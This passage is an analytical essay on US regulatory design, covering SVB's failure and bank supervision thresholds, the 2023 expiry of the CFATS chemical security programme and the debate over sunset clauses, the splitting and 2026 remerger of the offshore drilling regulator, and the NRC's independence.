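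The run was also too fast for rules that run on quarterly and 90-day schedules. On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

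GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had concerns as early as 2018 about SVB and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. By the time it failed, SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the number at similar banks. But supervisors did not downgrade its ratings until August 2022, and then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement that they never delivered. Because SVB's capital ratios were so high, the 1991 system did not require them to act faster. GAO put the expected cost of the two failures to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion.

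### How the size thresholds moved

Prompt corrective action was not the only protection for which SVB's size mattered. Dodd-Frank had also required stricter standards for banks with $50 billion or more in assets. The 2018 law that raised this line to $250 billion let the Fed keep standards for banks above $100 billion, and in 2019 the Fed wrote a lighter version of them for most banks in that range. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, and even the lighter rules then came with long transition periods. The Federal Reserve's review compares what applied to SVB when it failed with what would have applied without the 2018 law and the rules that followed it:

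| Requirement | Rules in force in March 2023 | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio (enough easily sold assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals) | Not yet; a version set at 70% was due in late 2023 | Full requirement |
| Stress test by the Fed | First one due in 2024 | First one in 2020, then every year |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | None | Annual and mid-year |
| Unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities | Left out of capital | Counted in capital |
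| Countercyclical buffer | Not applicable | Applicable, but set at zero |

The liquidity rule shows how much the threshold mattered. In December 2022 SVB would have scored 103% on the reduced version, a pass, and 91% on the full one, a shortfall of about $8 billion. By February 2023 the shortfall had grown to about $14 billion. An extra $14 billion would not have stopped a run that took $40 billion in a day. But the earlier rules, which required quarterly public disclosure, would have revealed the problem about a year before the run, because SVB had been below the full requirement in every month of data from March 2022.

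The Fed also raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. The hours it scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. The rules weakened both because the Fed raised the threshold and because supervisors used their existing powers less.

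Accounts differ on how much of the failure this explains. The Fed blames the 2018 changes. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts that SVB's managers and supervisors failed but blames inflation and the Fed's interest rate rises instead. Rising rates did cause the losses, but rules on liquidity and interest rate risk are meant to help banks survive such shocks. The Fed's review, which was written with hindsight, lists the bank's managers first among the causes and warns that it is hard to divide the blame after a single event. Under the earlier rules, the full liquidity requirement would have applied to SVB only because its foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion, so the bank might have kept its foreign business small to avoid it.

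### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The triggers set in 1991 are still based on capital. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to add others, based on signs such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. GAO had also asked the Fed for clear, measurable criteria for moving from a warning to enforcement, and in August 2026 the Fed was still reviewing its procedures. The FDIC changed its procedures in 2023 to require examiners to consider stronger action when a bank leaves a problem uncorrected, but GAO pointed out that examiners could still decide to do nothing.

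*FRB Vice Chair for Supervision Outlines Proposals to Recalibrate Bank Capital Framework* describes a proposal that would repair part of the measure by making large banks start counting unrealised gains and losses in their capital, phased in over five years. But the proposal belongs to a package that lowers requirements overall. Fed staff estimate that required common equity would fall by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next tier and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Fed's board voted six to one in March 2026 to put the proposals out for comment. Michael Barr, who had ordered the SVB review, dissented and called large cuts "unnecessary and unwise", according to Business Standard's *US Fed proposes easing bank capital rules to free funds for lending* (2026).

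Regulators have already finalised a change for small banks, which may use a single leverage ratio in place of the risk-based rules. *Supervision and regulation* (Bowman, 2026), testimony by the Fed's vice chair for supervision, describes a requirement of 8% and a grace period of four quarters, up from two, for banks that fall below it. The longer grace period is easy to defend for one small bank with a temporary problem, but it also gives a failing bank six more months. Nearly half of the 270 failures after 2007 came within two quarters of the bank becoming undercapitalised.

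Regulators are considering raising the size thresholds further. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its strictest risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* says this would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, though the agency could still apply the standards to a smaller bank it judged risky. Holloway (2026), *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports*, describes a Reuters report that the Fed was drafting plans to raise its own oversight thresholds.

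Bowman argues for revising such thresholds because a fixed dollar figure becomes stricter as prices and the economy grow, so banks that only grow with the economy come under rules written for much larger ones. Banking Dive reported that in January 2026 she suggested tying thresholds to nominal GDP, and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* describes a plan to index the dollar figures in the Fed's own rules every five years. This would fix a real fault and could also make large one-off increases harder to justify. Nominal US GDP grew by a little under 40% between 2010 and 2018, so indexing would have raised Dodd-Frank's threshold from $50 billion to about $70 billion, not to $250 billion. It would have put the comptroller's threshold, set in 2014, below $100 billion today. SVB, with $212 billion of assets, would have been above both.

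## The US chemical security law that expired

The federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), ended in 2023 because Congress did not renew the law they depended on. That law had a sunset clause, and its last extension ran out on 27 July 2023. By contrast, Congress had to pass a law in 2018 to raise the size threshold for strict bank supervision.

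### What plants had to do

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials feared that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant near a town or steal chemicals to make a weapon. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write security rules, and the programme began in 2007, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). In its later years a DHS agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ran it in four steps:

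1. A plant that held more than a set quantity of any of some 300 listed chemicals reported this to CISA. The list covered chemicals that could harm people if released, that thieves could use in weapons, or that saboteurs could exploit.
2. CISA decided which plants were high-risk, mainly from the amounts and concentrations they held. In 2023 it counted about 3,200, or 7% of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities.
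3. Each high-risk plant wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access and cyber security.
4. CISA inspected the plants every two years and could order them to correct faults.

Congress had exempted some sites, including public water systems and ports that already came under a maritime security law.

One of the standards required plants to check staff and unescorted visitors for links to terrorism. Companies have no access to the government's terrorist watchlist, so CISA let them send in names or rely on other federal programmes that already vetted people. These checks started only in December 2015, at the highest-risk plants, and did not cover all plants until July 2019. They cost CISA about $500,000 a year. GAO reports that CISA was continuously vetting about 500,000 people by the time the programme ended.

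### Renewed several times, then not

Congress never made the programme permanent. The 2006 provision was part of a spending law and had a three-year limit. Congress extended it through later spending laws until a separate act in 2014 gave the programme a firmer basis. In 2019 Congress extended the programme for 15 months. In a speech archived by Vote Smart, a House member who supported that bill hoped to use the time to write a long-term law. The pandemic relief law of March 2020 added a few more months. The president then signed a three-year renewal one day before the deadline, according to HS Today's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*.

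The same thing nearly happened in 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the law for another two years, and a supporter again said on the floor that the extension would give committees time to consider improvements. But on 26 July a motion to take up the House bill was blocked in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), and senators then left for recess.

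The objection came from Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, who said the programme favoured big businesses and overburdened small ones. The bill's sponsors were still negotiating with his office on the final day, but he refused to make a deal before the deadline and predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. One senator could block the bill because the Senate can pass a bill at once only if nobody objects, and the sponsors had no time left for debates and votes.

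Paul had little support from the industry. Six months later, trade groups were still asking Congress to bring the rules back. Chris Jahn, the president of the American Chemistry Council, told reporters that regulators and industry were for once on the same side, according to Chemistry World's *US industry leaders repeat calls to reinstate security programme*. Companies wanted access to the watchlist and feared that states would write conflicting rules, and a Nebraska legislator had already proposed a state rule.

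### What the lapse changed

CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* announced that the agency could no longer require reports, inspect plants or make them follow their security plans. It had been doing about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of them had found a security gap, according to HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*. By early 2024 CISA estimated that it had missed about 900 inspections, which would leave undetected gaps at more than 300 plants. It also estimated that 54,000 people had gained or sought access to sensitive areas without a watchlist check. CISA wanted its powers back, and it based both estimates on its earlier rates.

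The watchlist checks had rarely found anyone. DHS counted 13 matches over the life of the programme, about one for every 38,000 people vetted. That is a little under one every six months, consistent with CISA's estimate that it had probably missed one match in the first six months after the law expired. A match doesn't prove that a person was planning an attack. But the checks were cheap, and an insider with access to the right chemicals could do enormous damage.

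It's hard to say whether plants have become less secure since the programme ended. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed the effects, and when GAO tried to analyse the old inspection records, it found that CISA no longer kept them in a usable form. Inspections had been the main source of evidence on whether plants were following the rules, so the lapse removed both the rules and the means of judging whether they were needed. If nobody is looking for security gaps, they will go unnoticed until someone exploits one, which makes Paul's prediction difficult to check.

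Congress had not restored the programme by mid-November 2026. CISA still offers voluntary help through its ChemLock scheme but has stopped most on-site assessments. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Government-wide staff cuts caused this drop, more than a year after the lapse, and would make the programme harder to restart. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary form of watchlist vetting, but DHS rejected this, citing legal, privacy and cost problems.

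On 13 November 2026 the authorities found a bomb at an ethanol plant in Peoria, Illinois, and about 5,000 people had to leave the area. Prosecutors charged a man with emailing the plant a threat, and news reports identified him as an employee, according to Chemical Processing's *BioUrja Employee Indicted After Bomb Found at Illinois Plant* (2026). The old rules might not have prevented this. A watchlist check would have caught him only if he was already on the list, though high-risk plants also had to run ordinary background checks. In 2023 the American Chemistry Council had wanted the rules renewed. When the magazine asked three years later whether Congress should look at the programme again, the council's spokesman said that this was "complicated to answer" because so much time had passed.

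### The case for expiry dates

Roberta Romano proposes expiry dates because of her "iron law" that laws passed in a crisis are flawed and hard to correct. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that legislators act hastily because they want to be re-elected. Waiting until experts understand a crisis would produce a better law, but it looks like inaction. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. She argues that its requirements on audit committees and internal controls had little support in research and did not help financial firms withstand the crisis of 2007–2009.

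She thinks leaving the details to agencies does not solve the problem, because Congress gives them too many rules to write in too little time. She suspects legislators like the arrangement anyway, because they can take credit if a rule works and blame the agency if it doesn't.

Flawed laws then survive for a long time. Congress took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking, although by then there was broad agreement that it caused problems. It took eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, and eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements. Romano therefore proposes that crisis laws should expire after five or six years. Before then, an expert panel would review how the law worked, and Congress would have to vote again to keep it. In the meantime, agencies could grant waivers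 and run small experiments for the panel to study.

Her evidence shows that laws are slow to change, but she picked laws she considers bad. The same slowness protects good laws, and a sunset clause removes that protection from good and bad laws alike.

Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, made a broader case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that they suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little about these risks at first but can draw on several years of experience when they vote on renewal. An end date also limits the damage from overreaction, since a law passed in fear lapses unless a later, calmer legislature renews it. And it gives Congress leverage over the agency in charge, which has to come back and explain how it has used its powers.

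The Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the 2001 attacks, shows how this can work. The act gave the government wide surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress held hearings on them that year and briefly extended the deadline twice while senators argued over safeguards. In March 2006 it made 14 of the provisions permanent and gave the other two a new end date. It also let recipients of certain secret orders for records challenge them in court, and told the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI used its powers.

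That deadline forced a bargain because the government badly wanted to keep the powers and had to make concessions to the senators who could block renewal. A deadline makes people negotiate only if both sides would be worse off without a deal. In 2023, the chemical programme's supporters had a great deal to lose from a lapse, but Paul had nothing to lose, so the deadline gave him no reason to negotiate.

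### Why critics distrust them

John Coffee and Brett McDonnell object to the timing of the renewal vote. Five or six years after a crisis, the industry has usually regained its advantage, so the vote would take place when conditions are worst for the law's supporters. Coffee argues that a sunset clause forces someone to organise scattered investors all over again in calm times, and McDonnell worries similarly about a renewal that falls due in a boom.

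Romano's argument about Congress can also be used against her proposal. She says checks and balances make a bad law hard to repeal. They make a good law just as hard to renew, because renewal has to get past the same committees, Senate and president. A group that could never find a majority for repeal may still be able to block a renewal.

The chemical programme's expiry supports part of this argument. The public was inattentive, as Paul expected, and one opponent was able to end the programme, which he could not have done through a repeal bill, since only one House member voted against renewal. But while critics usually blame the regulated companies, here the large companies that had to follow the rules wanted to keep them. So a sunset clause can end a rule even if the industry supports it, which makes the clause riskier than Coffee's and McDonnell's arguments alone would suggest.

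Romano could reply that the programme had the deadline she proposes but not the expert panel that would have to report before the vote. An early review might have dealt with Paul's complaint about small companies. But it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome in July 2023, because a good report would have persuaded only people who already agreed, and the Senate would still have needed every senator's consent.

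Each renewal deadline adds to the risk that a programme will lapse. If a programme has a 90% chance of renewal each time and never comes back after a lapse, its chance of lasting twenty years is about 66% (0.9^4) with a deadline every five years, and about 35% (0.9^10) with a deadline every two years. Congress gave the chemical programme short extensions that were meant to leave time for improvements, but they exposed it to this risk more often.

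Most expiring laws fare better than this one, but legislators often renew them without reconsidering them. In September 2026 Congress extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under the main US law on toxic substances until 11 December. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that both chambers had held hearings that year on amending the law, but postponed the changes as the midterm elections approached. The deadline did not lead to the second look that Romano and Gersen want such deadlines to produce.

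### Expiry or review as the default

Much of the dispute is about what happens if nobody acts. Romano's sunset clause would then let the law expire, unlike a permanent law or the periodic review that McDonnell suggests.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who has to win a vote | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | The rule stays | Opponents, to end it | A bad rule lasts for decades |
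| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Supporters, to keep it | A good rule lapses, or is renewed without a proper look |
| Periodic review | The rule stays | Whoever wants a change | The review comes late or has no effect |

If Congress had given the chemical programme a periodic review instead of an end date, Paul's objection would have blocked the improvements and left the rules in force. Small companies with a fair complaint would have kept paying. Romano would count this as a serious drawback, and for a rule such as the old cap on deposit interest she would be right. But for a rule against rare disasters, letting a useful rule lapse is a worse error than keeping a burdensome one. A burdensome rule costs companies money each year, but Congress can relax it later. A lapse could allow an irreversible disaster, and the chemical programme shows how hard it can be to bring a lapsed rule back.

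### Expiry dates as a way to remove rules

On 9 April 2025 President Trump ordered four agencies to add expiry dates to their existing energy rules: the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission and gas pipelines between states. In the order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, he complained that regulators had written far too many rules and often gone beyond what Congress enacted. The name comes from zero-based budgeting, in which every item must be justified afresh in each new budget.

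Each covered rule gets a "conditional sunset date". Before that date, the agency must invite comments on the rule's costs and benefits. It can then extend the rule for up to five years at a time if it finds an extension warranted. Otherwise the rule disappears from the federal code. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) compares this to a Texas law under which state agencies close unless the legislature renews them. In Texas, however, a standing commission with its own staff first reviews each agency, and elected legislators then decide whether to renew it.

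The federal order lets an agency decide whether a rule expires, either by acting or by doing nothing. Under ordinary US law, an agency that wants to repeal a rule must give reasons, and a court can strike down the repeal if the reasons are poor. One critic of the Energy Department's version argued that the department's rules could expire even if it never held the promised comment period. Romano wants an expiry date so that legislators will reconsider a law they passed in haste. Under the order, an agency can drop a rule without anyone reconsidering it, even one it wrote carefully over several years.

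So far the order has removed less than its wording suggests. FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (October 2025) gave expiry dates to 53 regulations that FERC called "outdated and unnecessary". Foley & Lardner's *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions* (2025), a law firm's note on two of the areas affected, concluded that "not much" would change. FERC used a quick procedure in which a rule takes effect without a prior proposal unless someone raises a serious objection. It had to withdraw one provision after such an objection, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to withdraw part of its own version.

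The Energy Department tried the same procedure in May 2026 for 21 sections of its regulations. Most were administrative, but they included protections for contractors' employees who report wrongdoing and penalties for breaches of classified information security. The department withdrew the rule because of critical comments on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, according to National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal remains open under the slower, normal procedure.

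FERC's 53 regulations were due to expire on 5 December 2026. On 2 November the White House budget office announced that it had received another final rule on the subject from FERC. Chemical Facility Security News suspected that FERC wanted to extend some of the expiry dates (*FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB*, 2026).

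## Splitting and remerging the offshore drilling regulator

Unlike the chemical security rules, which ended because Congress did not vote to renew them, the US offshore drilling regulator has been reorganized repeatedly without any vote. Interior Secretaries created it in 1982, split it in 2010–2011 and remerged two of its three parts in 2026, each time by signing an order. The split was meant to end a dual mandate, in which one agency had to both promote the industry and keep it safe.

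### One agency with three jobs

The federal government owns the seabed beyond state waters. Oil companies bid for leases on tracts of it and pay a royalty, a share of the value of what they produce. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, auctioned the leases, collected the money, and wrote and enforced the safety rules. Its leases accounted for about 27% of US oil and 15% of US gas production, according to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021).

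This combination was itself a reform. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey collected the royalties, and a commission accused it of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Survey also shared the offshore work with another agency, an arrangement that the House Appropriations Committee blamed for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's history of the agency's reorganisations, reports that the merger had broad support and was criticised mainly for leaving out oil and gas on land.

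The conflict of interest was financial. Royalties depend on production, so a safety rule that delays a well or makes it more expensive reduces them. Officials who sell leases have a similar reason to favour drilling.

Congress added to the pressure. In 1995 it waived royalties on many deepwater leases, although companies did not yet have the technology to drill safely at such depths. Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified and found that offshore regulation was a substantial topic in 22 of them between 1982 and 1995. Between 1996 and 2009 only one was about regulation, and it mostly covered drilling on land. Those were quiet years, and federal offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels since 1975. Less than three weeks before the disaster, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

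### What the investigators found

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the sea before engineers capped the well in July.

Obama appointed a bipartisan commission, which reported in January 2011. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, it traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, its cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner Transocean. It also blamed the government. A passage reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) describes rules that left many critical decisions to the industry. The rules did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The Macondo crew did such a test, and their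 misreading of it was a major cause of the blowout.

The commissioners did not think MMS was solely responsible. Its funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation. But the commissioners thought the dual mandate had made MMS a weaker regulator, and that it had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). One of the commission's co-chairs said three former directors had described revenue as consistently taking priority over safety, according to E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011).

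In the agency's most notorious scandal, the department's inspector general found in 2008 that staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. They worked in a unit of about 50 people that took royalties in the form of oil and gas. After the spill, critics cited the scandal as a sign that the industry had captured the regulator, though the unit had no part in inspecting rigs.

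### The split of 2010–2011

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the split on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. The revenue office became separate that October. Leasing and safety were harder to separate, and a temporary agency held both until 1 October 2011, when two new bureaus replaced it. Interior Department (2011) said that MMS had "inherently conflicted missions". The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management would sell leases, review companies' exploration plans and carry out environmental studies. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement would write safety rules, issue drilling permits and inspect rigs.

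| Period | Leasing | Safety | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–2010 | MMS | MMS | MMS, in a separate division |
| 2011–2026 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Since July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

The commission asked Congress and the administration to go further and create an independent safety agency inside the department, led by someone with a fixed term to insulate them from politics. The safety bureau got its own director and budget, but the director had no fixed term.

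Carrigan argues that the split changed little in practice. The revenue staff had always worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff on the Gulf coast. Leasing and safety staff had worked closely together and continued to do so. In 2012 GAO found that the two new bureaus still shared a computer system and a New Orleans office building. A task force had identified 49 points at which they depended on each other and had arranged for work to keep flowing between them. One official told GAO that staff would still be able to "walk down the hall" to settle a question with the other bureau.

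### Did the split make drilling safer?

There is no good direct evidence on whether the split made a major spill less likely. There has been no spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since 2010, but there had been none in the 35 years before it either, and MMS ran offshore safety for most of that time. One such disaster in 36 years suggests a yearly chance of about 1 in 36. If the split did not reduce that chance, the probability of 15 years without another would still be about 66% ((35/36)^15).

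Smaller accidents are common enough to count, but any improvement could have several causes, because other changes came at about the same time as the split. In October 2010 the department tightened its rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. It also required companies to adopt safety management plans, which had been voluntary. Oil companies built equipment to contain a deepwater leak, and Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds for the department.

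The best evidence for separation comes from abroad. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, according to a law review article by Weaver. The commission thought that differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. Britain and Norway had separated leasing from safety long before the United States, but they had also long required companies to show how they would control their own risks, so it is unclear how much the separation contributed to the gap.

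### The merger of 2026

The first Trump administration considered recombining the two bureaus, and the second announced a plan to do so in April 2026. On 10 July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Secretary's Order 3451, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which took effect immediately. It gives the new agency all the functions of the leasing and safety bureaus and leaves the revenue office separate. Burgum gives three main reasons.

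He argues first that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not how MMS was organised. This fairly describes the immediate causes, but it leaves out what the commission said about weak rules and the dual mandate. A safety regulator's job also includes catching companies' mistakes, so those mistakes don't show that the regulator was well organised.

Burgum accepts part of the argument for separation, since he keeps the revenue office apart to avoid conflicts of interest. But if Carrigan is right, the revenue staff were already separate in practice before 2010. In that case, the order keeps the separation that had made the least difference and reverses the new one between leasing and safety.

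His second reason is that the safety rules written since the disaster remain in force. They were in force when he signed, and the Interior Department promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" on its web page about the change, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. In early August, however, the new agency proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The proposal would revise several requirements, including those on relief rigs, containment equipment and the live monitoring of blowout preventers, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The department says the changes give companies flexibility and keep its power to impose extra safeguards.

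The merger probably didn't cause this proposal, which carries out an earlier presidential order on Alaskan resources. A separate safety bureau might have proposed the same thing. When the merger was announced, the environmental group NRDC complained that the administration was already "gutting" the Well Control Rule, one of the main reforms that followed the disaster (*Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The safety bureau was still separate then, but that had not prevented the change. Both bureaus answered to the same Secretary.

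The third reason is duplication. Two bureaus needed two sets of managers, administrators and computer systems to oversee nearly 1,300 offshore structures, and their staff had to coordinate constantly. The 49 points of dependence that GAO identified give this some support. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, said that overlapping agencies cause inconsistencies and delays (Newsday, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee made a similar complaint in 1982, when it endorsed the creation of MMS.

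### Staff cuts and objections

The cuts may go beyond duplicate managers. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%. A House spending bill would cut the leasing bureau's budget by 20% and the safety bureau's by 11%. Burgum told a hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and was centralising communications, computing and personnel staff in his own office to get more people into "the jobs that actually matter". The order requires the new agency's director to expand the inspection programme and report on it by July 2027, but sets no minimum number of inspectors.

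Two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would remove the "firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety. The commission's former lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former longtime offshore regulator, was less worried and thought safety could still be a focus if the new agency was designed properly.

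On that view, much depends on who can overrule the safety staff. The order gives the director nine months to set "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcement, but it doesn't require the head of safety to be independent of the people selling leases. The first acting director, Matthew Giacona, was also acting head of the leasing bureau, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration* (2026). Mike Olsen had replaced him by the autumn.

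The agency's leasing is expanding into deep-sea mining. On 19 November it auctioned two leases near American Samoa, the first of their kind in the United States. Three days earlier, a court had ordered the National Marine Fisheries Service, a different agency, to redo a rushed review of the risks to endangered species. AP's *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa* (2026) reports that the Marine Minerals Administration began a new consultation but did not delay the sale. This is weak evidence about safety on oil rigs, but it does show that the agency went ahead with leasing while an environmental question was still open.

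### The part Congress played

Congress could have made the split harder to undo. Carrigan found six bills introduced after the explosion that would have set the regulator's structure in law, and five of them would have put leasing, safety and revenue in separate organisations. The House passed one of the six in July 2010, but none became law, so the split still depended on Salazar's order.

By then attention was fading. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August coverage was approaching its usual level. Congress held 14 hearings with the regulator's staff in 2010 and five in 2012. In a March 2010 Gallup poll, people who put economic growth ahead of the environment led by 15 percentage points. The disaster reversed this for a time, but a year later their lead was 18 points.

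Congress had even less of a role in the merger. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* that several senators seemed unaware of the plan days after its announcement. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the department, accused Burgum of breaking the law by not notifying Congress in advance. Burgum based the order on the main offshore drilling statute and a 1950 reorganisation plan that lets the Secretary assign the department's work. The merger needed no vote in Congress, so no senator could stop it the way one senator had ended the chemical security programme, by objecting to its renewal.

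If the bureaus had been split by a statute, like the one that separated the nuclear regulator, Burgum would have had to win over both houses of Congress to merge them again. The statute would not have prevented the budget cuts or the proposal on Arctic drilling, since neither requires changing the bureaus.

Carrigan thinks the split was better for being easy to reverse. He argues that the public's alarm was temporary, and that a largely symbolic reform satisfied the demand for action without committing the country to a policy it would not want for long. He treats people's opinions in calm years as their true preferences. But if McDonnell is right about availability bias, people underestimate rare disasters in calm years, and the polls of March 2010 may have been as distorted as those taken during the spill.

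## The independence of the US nuclear regulator

In 1974 Congress passed a law separating the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation, something it never did for offshore drilling. The law is still in force, so no president can merge the two jobs by executive order. But since 2025 President Trump has brought the safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under much closer control without changing the law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also removed a legal protection that the NRC's independence depended on.

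### Why Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. In 1955 one commissioner feared that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power at birth, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history published by a non-profit that promotes energy innovation.

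A dispute in 1956 made members of Congress doubt that the AEC could do both jobs. A company wanted to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's chairman told a hearing that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC was still reviewing whether to allow construction. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the AEC granted the permit anyway. After the reactor reached full power, its coolant system failed and two of its 103 fuel assemblies melted. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues reject the later claim that Detroit had a narrow escape.

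In the 1960s utilities applied to build many more reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Utilities wanted quicker decisions, and critics wanted stricter ones. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It moved the job of promoting nuclear power to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy, and the job of regulating safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

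The NRC has five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president can dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Congress gave the NRC no duty to promote nuclear power.

### Three Mile Island and the reaction to it

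On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A commission appointed by President Carter criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. It also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top", so the staff had apparently kept some of the habits that the split four years earlier was meant to end.

The NRC then turned its attention from licensing new reactors to watching the existing ones. It stationed two inspectors permanently at every plant, tightened its requirements for operators and revised its rules on emergency planning. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

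By the 1990s the pressure had reversed. In a 1994 study that utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed said the NRC retaliated when they did not do what it asked. In 1997 GAO complained instead that the NRC was tolerating declining performance at some plants. The following year Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk and measured performance. The NRC's chair said it was already working on this, and in 2000 it introduced a system that grades each problem by its importance for safety.

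Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the industry, liked the new system. This suggests that it fixed problems with the old one rather than weakening oversight. Still, protection from dismissal had not shielded the commissioners from a senator with influence over their budget.

### The changes since 2024

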